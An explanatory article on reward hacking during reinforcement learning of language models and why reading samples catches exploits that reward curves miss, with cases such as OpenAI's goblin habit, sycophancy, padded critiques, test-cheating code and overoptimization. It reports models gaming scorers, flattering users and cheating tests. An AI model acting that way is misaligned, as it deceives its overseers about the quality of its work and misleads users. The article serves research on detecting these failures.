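# What manual sample inspection caught that reward curves and win rates missed

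## What do training teams measure, and what does reading samples add?

Manual sample inspection means reading a language model's individual outputs, without a fixed metric, to see what the model is doing. It matters most in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. A training run can generate far more text than any team could read, so teams track a few averages, such as the mean score, how far the model has moved from its starting point, and the share of comparisons it wins or tests it passes.

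Those averages can rise while the answers stay the same or get worse. The problem predates chatbots. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described how a badly specified reward led a game-playing agent to collect reward at the expense of every other measure of success. With language models, people can usually find the evidence by reading the answers.

### One pass through the training loop

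Suppose a team wants a model that summarises emails. The training program draws a prompt from a stored collection, in this case an email saying that Tuesday's budget meeting has moved to Thursday at three. The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes a summary. This output is called a rollout. If the policy uses tools such as a search engine, the rollout includes every step it takes with them. A scorer gives the rollout a number. The program then changes the policy slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and draws the next prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of ChatGPT models similarly.

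A score is high only relative to other scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common update method, scores several rollouts for the same prompt and compares each score with the group (*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). If four summaries of the email score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.5, and the update favours the last summary regardless of why it scored 1.0.

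The scorer is often a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked contractors to rank four to nine outputs for the same prompt. They split each ranking into pairs, so that nine outputs yielded 36 comparisons, and trained the reward model to pick the preferred output in each pair. The model takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. It represents the log odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring output, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a preference for that output about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 to about 88%. The zero point is a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of answers their contractors had written. For contractors whose rankings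 were not used in training, their reward models picked the preferred output about 70% of the time.

Some teams instead use a judge, a language model with written instructions to grade an output or choose between two. Judges also miss some kinds of errors. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports an audit in which researchers submitted fixed strings as answers, including just the words "Thought process:" and random gibberish, and counted how many of 471 problems each judge marked as correctly answered. For code and mathematics, a simpler scorer may be enough: a program that runs tests or compares the final answer with a stored one, then returns 1 or 0.

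The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up, whatever scorer produces it. It stands in for the quality people want, but matches it only loosely. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a reward model trained almost perfectly with today's tools is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users. An exploit is a behaviour that raises a score without providing the quality the score should measure, and a policy that learns an exploit is reward hacking.

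Many training runs also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts away from it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into one kind of output, and it keeps the policy's text similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

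### The signals

The reward curve plots the average proxy reward over the batch of rollouts at each training step. Because training directly optimizes this average, the curve rises both in a healthy run and in one where the policy has found an exploit.

Gold reward is a check on the proxy reward. People or a stronger reward model score the same kind of output, but the policy does not train on those scores. Teams again look at the average. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and trained policies against smaller reward models that had learned from the larger model's choices.

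In those experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell as training continued. Overoptimization is training past that peak, where proxy reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy may score very well on new prompts, but the reward model's scores are no longer a reliable measure of quality. Testing on held-out prompts therefore doesn't protect against overoptimization if the same reward model scores them.

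KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is calculated by sampling outputs from the policy and averaging the log ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to each output. The result is in nats. A value of zero means that the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs. A larger value means that the policy has changed, for better or worse, and Lambert notes that a very large one can point to a bug or a broken model.

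A win rate is the share of comparisons a policy wins when a person or a judge picks the better of two outputs, one from the policy and one from another source. It depends heavily on the opponent. People preferred Ouyang and colleagues' largest model to plain GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

A pass rate is the share of tasks that an automatic check marks as solved. If a model attempts 200 programming tasks and its code passes the tests on 130 of them, the pass rate is 65%. The same check often provides the reward during training, in which case the reward curve and the pass rate carry almost the same information.

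All five numbers are averages over many outputs. A mean reward of 0.8 over a thousand summaries could come from a thousand that each score about 0.8, or from 800 that score 1 and 200 that score 0.

### What readers do

Manual inspection takes three forms, which reveal different things. The simplest is reading random samples. Someone who reads fifty random rollouts gets a fair picture of what the policy usually writes, but may easily miss a behaviour that appears once in a thousand outputs. Stiennon and colleagues published random summaries next to the original posts, so outsiders can do the same.

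A reader can also sort the rollouts by score and start at the top. Outputs that exploit a weakness in the scorer tend to gather there, even while they are still too rare to show up in a small random sample. But the top of the list doesn't show how common the behaviour is, and reading it does little to expose an exploit that adds only a small bonus to each output's score.

Testers interact freely with the model later, once it is finished. OpenAI calls its version "vibe checks". Before a launch, experienced model designers spend considerable time with the model and judge whether its responses feel helpful, respectful and consistent with the company's written account of how its models should behave. Testers can try anything, including long conversations unlike any training prompt. They do not see how a reward model would have scored the responses, so finding the cause of an odd behaviour takes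 separate work.

Some developers list reviews of training behaviour separately from tests of the finished model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the company's testing of that model, has one entry for a company-wide testing exercise and another for a review of behaviour during reinforcement learning. For newer models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains a training data review with a part on reward hacking and lying in training environments.

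People read samples for two purposes, grading and noticing. Grading means placing an output on a known scale. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers scored summaries from one to seven on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Ouyang and colleagues added yes-or-no questions, such as whether an output made up facts. Once averaged, these grades become one more metric, and they cover only the questions that someone thought to put on the form.

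People who read a model's outputs can notice a habit that no metric was set up to track. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how GPT-5.1 began mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. No failing evaluation or jump in a training metric revealed the habit. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few of these mentions asked colleagues to include the two words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody would have counted the words if the researcher had not brought them up.

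Testers' impressions are easy to overrule when no measurement supports them. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers reported that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for excessive agreeableness, and its other evaluations looked good. It released the update and began withdrawing it within days. According to the AI company Prime Intellect, much of what researchers know about reward hacking also comes from people who noticed something wrong in a deployed model and traced it back to the reward that caused it.

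Reading samples is slow, and rollouts have grown longer as models have learned to use tools. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, described manual monitoring as the only general strategy against reward hacking at the time, and as unlikely to scale. Software now does some of the reading. *SearchArt* (2026), a project to train search agents, built an automated system to inspect rollouts because a policy's behaviour changes during training and fixed rules could not list every exploit in advance. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used automatic scanners to pick out suspicious transcripts for people to review, which led them to flaws they would have been unlikely to find by random reading alone. Many of the verdicts still required knowing what the benchmark's designers had intended.

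### Six kinds of exploit

Most documented exploits fall under one of six headings, though one output can belong to several. The sample lines are invented. The first five respond to the email about the budget meeting, and the last comes from a programming task.

- Degenerate text no longer works as language. It may consist of one word over and over, stray symbols, or an opening phrase with nothing after it. Learned scorers can react strangely to text unlike their training data, and Lambert mentions rare word fragments that happen to push a score up. *"Thursday Thursday budget Thursday meeting Thursday Thursday."*

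- Copying or padding fills the output with material that scores well and adds nothing. In mathematics training that *ScalePRM* (2025) describes, the policy tried the problem at hand and then appended a different problem with its solution already worked out. The reward model gave full marks even though the policy had failed the real problem. Plain length can pay too. When a human edit had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred the edited version only 63% of the time, against 76% for people. *"The meeting is on Thursday, which is to say not on Tuesday, the day on which it was previously due to take place, but on Thursday."*

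- Verbal habits are words or turns of phrase that spread through unrelated answers because a scorer slightly favours them. Each instance is harmless, and a reader has to see many outputs before the repetition stands out. OpenAI traced its goblins largely to a reward for a playful, "nerdy" personality. *"A mischievous gremlin has carried the budget meeting off to Thursday at three."*

- Flattery wins approval by praising or agreeing with the user. Researchers also call it sycophancy, and it goes beyond compliments: the GPT-4o update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, by OpenAI's account. *"What a superbly organised email, and what an inspired decision to choose Thursday!"*

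- Convincing wrong answers sound right to a scorer that cannot check them. The best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, has drawn criticism for its set-up. In one of its tasks, questions about a story, the reward model never saw the story, as ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* points out. It could not reward correctness and probably rewarded plausible argument instead, so the result may reveal more about that set-up than about ordinary training. *"As the second sentence of the email confirms, the meeting will stay on Tuesday."*

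- Cheating the automatic check means satisfying the test without doing the task. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, of a course on the subject, describes models that exploit graders, test programs and tools instead of solving the problem. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered by Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The invented line is a function that should add up any list of expenses, written for a test whose one list comes to 42: `def total(expenses): return 42`

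## Which exploits did the reward curve hide?

Because of how a policy is updated, the reward curve rises whether the policy learns its task or an exploit. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, to a first approximation, one small, idealised update changes the average quality of a policy's outputs by β · Cov(Q, R), where Q is real quality, R is the reward and β sets the size of the update. The covariance is positive if better outputs tend to get higher rewards, and negative if worse outputs do.

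The same formula gives the change in average reward. Replacing Q with R turns the covariance into a variance, so average reward changes by β · Var(R). Because a variance is never negative, average reward rises whenever the scores differ, while quality can rise or fall. Real runs are noisier, but this asymmetry remains.

This example reuses the four summaries of the budget-meeting email and assumes the policy writes each of them equally often. The quality figures below are invented. In the healthy run, the top-scoring summary is also the best one. In the other run, it is the worst, full of padding that the scorer rewards.

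| Summary | Reward | Real quality, healthy run | Real quality, run with an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Change in the average | +0.09β | +0.055β | −0.045β |

The team plots only the reward column, which is the same in both runs.

The height of the reward curve is no better guide than its slope. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), the reward fell and then recovered to its earlier level, but by then the answers had shrunk to nine tokens with no reasoning. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. All 60 runs started from the same model but produced very different ones. Some claimed humanlike feelings, one produced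 hyphenated word salad, and one wrote that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, but it shows why transcripts need to be read, since any of these models could have given itself a 9 and even a quick look at their answers tells them apart.

Researchers need a second measurement to separate learning from exploitation. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, tracks a "true reward" for each model it trains. It also measures what share of the answers that pass the visible tests do so by cheating. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward would count all the passing answers as successes.

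### The goblins

The tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins is the best-documented habit that no training curve revealed. In each round of the investigation, people noticed something before anyone counted it. The first round, in November 2025, was a word count that followed complaints from users and a request from one researcher.

OpenAI did not find the result especially alarming at the time. A single "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming. The 175% rise for "goblin" meant 2.75 times as many mentions, but the word could still be rare. If one answer in ten thousand had contained it before, fewer than three in ten thousand would contain it afterwards.

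A few months later, with GPT-5.4, both users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time the analysis also looked at which users were seeing the goblin mentions. ChatGPT let users choose a personality at the time, and the "Nerdy" one was instructed to be a playful and wise mentor who punctures pretension through language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly.

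To find the reward responsible, OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This comparison holds the task fixed, so easy or difficult prompts cannot explain the gap. But answers with a goblin in them were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The audit therefore shows that goblins and high scores went together, but not that the word itself raised the score. It also counts datasets without giving the size of the advantage in each. Whether the word itself raised the score hardly matters for training, because an update reinforces whatever the high-scoring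 rollouts have in common, including features that contributed nothing to the score. The curve of the Nerdy reward can look the same whether answers become wittier or just mention more goblins.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so this did not yet explain the goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without those instructions and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the behavior had transferred from Nerdy conversations to ordinary ones.

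Training on the model's own writing could then strengthen the habit. Developers often collect rollouts and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A goblin in a well-rewarded rollout could therefore become an example for a later model. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of verbal tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, which a word count alone could not have shown because it leaves out the surrounding text.

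In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also filtered creature words out of training data and removed the reward that favoured them, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried the new model in Codex immediately noticed it mentioning goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction OpenAI then added to Codex, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality, so the habit no longer depended on that setting.

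Researchers outside the company can now study part of this process on a small scale. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer 10,000 user messages under instructions that copied the opening of the Nerdy prompt and asked for a goblin in every answer. They kept the answers that complied as fine-tuning data. When asked for the time in Perth, the model invokes "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". Fine-tuning on these answers trains a model by imitation, without a reward, so researchers can use the dataset to test how a habit spreads once it is in the examples, but not how a reward first selects it.

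Users and staff also gave the first warnings about GPT-4o's flattery. Developers can start counting words much earlier, during training, if they know which ones to count. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, three experts listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". These words became five to seven times as frequent during the training of a precursor called R1-Zero. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as evidence of better reasoning. Counting "goblin" during GPT-5.1's training would have been just as easy, if anyone had thought to do it.

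### Stories with stray symbols

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, and some of the text it produced was visibly broken. In the baseline method, a judge scored each story from 0 to 1 against a fixed rubric, a written list of criteria. The training reward rose close to its maximum.

Win rates, however, did not improve consistently during training. To measure them, another model, GPT-5.2, compared the policy's stories with those of the untrained model. Each evaluation covered 40 pairs of stories, and GPT-5.2 judged every pair seven times to reduce noise.

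One story contains a run of underscores, a plus sign and a hash in the middle of ordinary prose, which the rubric judge had let through. The symbols appear where the story should say which newspaper a reporter, Clara Morgan, has covered small-town oddities for, or for how many years. Motwani and colleagues classify this as reward hacking and describe stray non-English tokens in some of the baseline's stories. The stories had also become more repetitive, with a score for repeated phrases rising from 11.51 in the untrained model to 13.58.

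They do not report which sign came first. It could have been the win rate, somebody reading a story, or entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's choice of next word is), which fell steadily during the baseline run.

The damage was limited, since the baseline's stories still beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons. One printed story is not enough to tell how common the symbols were. The study's three professional annotators compared the untrained model only with the new method, so the study has no human evaluation of the baseline. The evidence shows only that a nearly perfect reward came with a modest gain and some broken text.

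Motwani and colleagues replaced the scores with comparisons and introduced the criteria one at a time. Under their method, a story's reward depends on how many of the other stories for the same prompt it beats. Each win is another story's loss, so the average reward stays at about one half whatever the policy learns. A rising reward curve therefore can't mislead a team using this method, but the team has to get all its evidence of progress elsewhere.

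### Critiques written for the score

Changing the reward can also replace one exploit with another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, where they trained a policy to serve as a reward model. The policy read two answers to a question, wrote a critique and named the better answer.

The simplest reward for this task is 1 if the policy's choice matches the human's and 0 otherwise. With only two options, a policy can easily be right for a bad reason. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the policy gets a reward of 1 for choosing the first answer, as the human did. But its critique calls both answers factually correct and prefers the first for its structure, whereas the human critic had marked the second down for historical errors.

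Even strong models often made the correct choice but gave a flawed critique. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the models' critiques with human ones, and judged the critique flawed in about 26% of Gemini's own correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a smaller model built for the task. These rates may be somewhat too high, since a sound objection that the human critic missed would also look like a mismatch. Still, a reward curve based only on the choices would include all of these cases as successes.

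To improve the critiques, Wang and colleagues added a process reward, a reward for the steps towards an answer, to the outcome reward for the final choice. It measured how closely the policy's critique resembled a human's. They first tried recall, the share of the human critic's points that also appear in the policy's critique. On 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, recall had agreed with the labels 94% of the time, more than any other measure they tested.

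Recall failed as a training reward. An extra point in a critique can never lower recall, so the policy learned to write too many. The training reward rose while benchmark scores fell, so in this case a benchmark exposed the problem. The earlier test could not have predicted this because it used critiques written before any model was rewarded for adding points.

Wang and colleagues settled on F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the policy's points that match a human one). If the human critic made two points and the policy makes twenty, including both of those, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.1, so F1 is about 0.18.

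In longer training runs, the policy got around this too, by repeating the same critique. Responses became far too long and the process reward rose implausibly high, while the outcome reward fell. Wang and colleagues say these abnormal curves alerted them to a problem, and they found the repetition behind it in the critiques themselves. They then instructed the model that measured similarity to check first whether the policy was repeating its arguments.

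### When two rewards part

This second exploit was visible in the training log because the log recorded the two rewards separately. A single curve of their sum could have hidden it. In the design that Wang and colleagues describe, a correct choice earns 1, and a good critique adds a bonus only if the choice is correct. Suppose the bonus is also 1, 70% of choices are correct, and 40% of those earn the bonus. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.98. If accuracy drops to 65% but 90% of correct choices earn the bonus, the average reward rises to about 1.24, even though the policy has become worse at choosing.

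*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar split between process and outcome rewards in agents that edit video. A judge gave process rewards for individual turns, which encouraged the agent to inspect the footage, reason and reflect. After the 30th update, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward declined. The study suggests that the agent overused these habits and used up its limited interactions before finishing the job. This kind of exploit is hard to spot by reading one turn at a time, because each inspection of the footage looks diligent. It is visible only over a whole rollout or in the outcome curve.

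The remedy was to phase out the process reward between updates 20 and 30. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three of the task types, against 0.559 for an agent trained on the outcome reward alone, and the study treats the two results as comparable. With a process reward of constant weight, the agent had done worse than the outcome-only agent on every task type but one, so the schedule mostly served to avoid that harm.

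The second curve can track something other than reward. In Motwani and colleagues' fiction experiments, models trained on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the score from a reward model for helpfulness rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The report attributes this to biases in the reward model, which the policy had learned to satisfy at the expense of complex reasoning. It prints both curves but no sample answers, so the public evidence doesn't show how the answers changed. As a precaution, DeepSeek used human-written data for tasks without a reliable reward and limited reinforcement learning on them to a few hundred steps.

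A second curve can fall without an exploit. DeepSeek's models tended to mix languages while reasoning, so the company added a reward for keeping to one. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency held steady with this reward and deteriorated without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, but coding scores were slightly lower. On a plot, this resembles the helpfulness case, because one measure does better while coding does worse. DeepSeek called the helpfulness case reward hacking, but accepted the lower coding scores here because people found the output easier to read.

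## Can a stronger reward model reveal what the first one rewards by mistake?

DeepSeek could use Codeforces for a second curve, but no automatic check can supply one for summaries, advice and most other writing. Teams can instead plot the proxy reward alongside a gold reward, which comes from people or a stronger reward model, and see where the two diverge. This works only if the two scorers make different mistakes, and reward models often make the same ones.

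### Summaries that pleaded for help

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early version of this check in 2020, with people as the second scorer. They trained several policies against one reward model and varied the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so some policies could pursue the reward much further than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries.

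Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimization, people's preference for them fell, while the reward model predicted more gains. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, did worse still. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with their reward models using best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grew, the quality of summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level than the quality of those chosen by the reward models.

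The writing had become odd in ways the falling curve doesn't show. Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries from a policy that had moved about 250 nats from the reference model. In one of the original posts, a 28-year-old man living in San Jose said he wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight summaries contain the phrase "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, a swear word and "pls". Six mention an attempted compromise, including one about a person who wants others to stop asking about the scars on their arms.

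Side by side, these summaries clearly follow one template with the details filled in, though any one of them could pass for a careless summary of an angry post. They still convey the rough gist of each post, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, so they would probably have passed a check for topic alone.

Researchers can also test for a suspected weakness directly by writing pairs of summaries in which one is deliberately worse. Stiennon and colleagues built several sets of these pairs. The table shows how often reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters scored the better summary higher.

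| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same, with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Author's summary | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Title of the post | The title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Author's summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

The pairs in the second row came only from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. The smaller model still scored the version with the pointless question higher about two-thirds of the time. A similar bias could explain why the overoptimized summaries contain pleas for help, although that policy had trained against an earlier 1.3B reward model.

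Using the 6.7B model as a gold model could have revealed the pointless question. But the model would have been a poor check on a policy that repeated titles or copied random sentences, because it did worse than the small model on both. A larger reward model can be better overall and still be worse at detecting a particular exploit.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall, using their 6B reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

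One formula described the gold reward well across the policies trained against these proxies:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward since the start of training, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The logarithm is natural. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Roughly, α sets the initial gain and β sets how soon overoptimization cancels it.

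With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.12 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

The gain peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, equals zero, which happens when log d = α/β − 1. In this example, that is 1, so d is about 2.72. The gain returns to zero when log d = α/β, which is 2 here, so d is about 7.39. Whatever the constants, the KL divergence at that point is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The proxy reward keeps growing roughly in proportion to d.

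Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Some of a proxy's score is noise, so a policy that selects for high scores partly selects for noise. This makes the gold reward grow more slowly than the proxy reward, which affects α. Under their simple assumptions about the noise, however, it cannot explain why quality falls. They attribute most of the fall, and so most of β, to text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

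A slightly different formula, d(α − βd), fits best-of-n sampling. It was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They warn that the formulas may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate their reward, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

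*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. With a loose limit on KL divergence, many runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the exact shape of the curve matters less than the rise and fall.

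The original experiments had not produced a clean rule for how much preference data helps, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. Using a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B, Aouad and colleagues found that the highest achievable gold reward grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the gold reward almost as well. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of KL divergence grows only with log M. They selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model, and have not yet tested the rule with trained policies or human preferences.

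More data therefore delays overoptimization but does not prevent it. A team does not know α and β in advance, so it still has to measure gold reward to find the peak in its own run.

### What the gold curve leaves out

A gold curve shows that quality fell and roughly when, but not which behaviour caused the fall. A policy that begs for help and one that pads every answer could produce the same curve, yet they would need different fixes.

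Gao and colleagues published some of the individual answers behind their average scores, including several to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They selected these answers by best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model.

| Samples to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
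| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly marks the tornado down, but it gives its highest score to the pothole, above the sponge, which is the right answer. Anyone who knows the riddle can see that the proxy and the gold model are both wrong, while the scores alone suggest that the search ended with its best answer. This is not a mistake within the experiment, which defines quality as the gold model's score, but it would mislead a team using such a model in place of human raters.

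This is only one riddle, and Gao and colleagues note that scores for single questions are much less regular than the averages. They also acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, and they caution that it may not carry over to real training because errors in different reward models may be correlated.

### Errors that reward models share

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models have in common. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

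Reward models disagreed much more about outputs that one of them had selected. When two reward models with different pretraining each selected the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining scored each other's selections more favorably, so a second reward model built from the same base as the first is a weak check on it.

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models into an ensemble and used their average or median score as the reward. With best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, using an ensemble of differently pretrained reward models gave a 90% win rate over the starting model, compared with 85.3% for a typical single reward model.

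Combining reward models into an ensemble did not stop every exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the trained policies' outputs, identified five ways they had drifted far from both the starting model and the preference data, and counted each one over the course of training. Policies trained to be helpful wrote lists in about half of their answers. Policies trained on summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer stretches of the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote very short summaries and left out numbers, which avoids getting them wrong. Policies trained with ensembles showed the same drift as those trained with the individual reward models.

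Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers, so checking the data for a bias towards lists would have found nothing. Eisenstein and colleagues found the policy's habit of writing lists by looking at its outputs.

They also scored the finished policies with two evaluators. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model from Google that was not trained on this data and was prompted to pick the better answer. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking. The win rates it assigned fell as policies moved further from the starting model, in cases where the larger reward model's scores still showed improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can overrate a policy when both depend on the same preference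 data. PaLM 2 also differed in other ways, including size and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

Averaging reward models reduces their random errors but doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose that five reward models each give padding an undeserved 0.5, and that each also makes its own random errors, typically of about 0.5. Averaging the five scores shrinks the random part to about 0.22 but leaves the 0.5 for padding unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges to one that satisfies the biased average.

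Disagreement within an ensemble can warn of an error that only some members make, but there is no disagreement when every member gives a high score to the same bad output. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point and cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially dependent. Choosing models from different companies did not guarantee independent errors.

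A larger reward model isn't necessarily a better check. *HARVE* (2026) reports tests of eight open reward models, from 0.6B to 20B parameters, on pairs of a good answer and one altered to exploit a scorer. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but each had at least one weak category. One 3B model chose correctly in only 21% of the pairs for an attack called hedge stripping, far worse than guessing. The 20B model did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories.

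### Judges that know more

Some stronger judges are harder to exploit. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems, using judges that had no access to the correct answers. The judges accepted more and more solutions, but accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 settings. There was little to gain, since training on the correct answers added only about five points for the larger policy and nothing detectable for the smaller one. Within a model family, policies fooled the larger judge less, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely.

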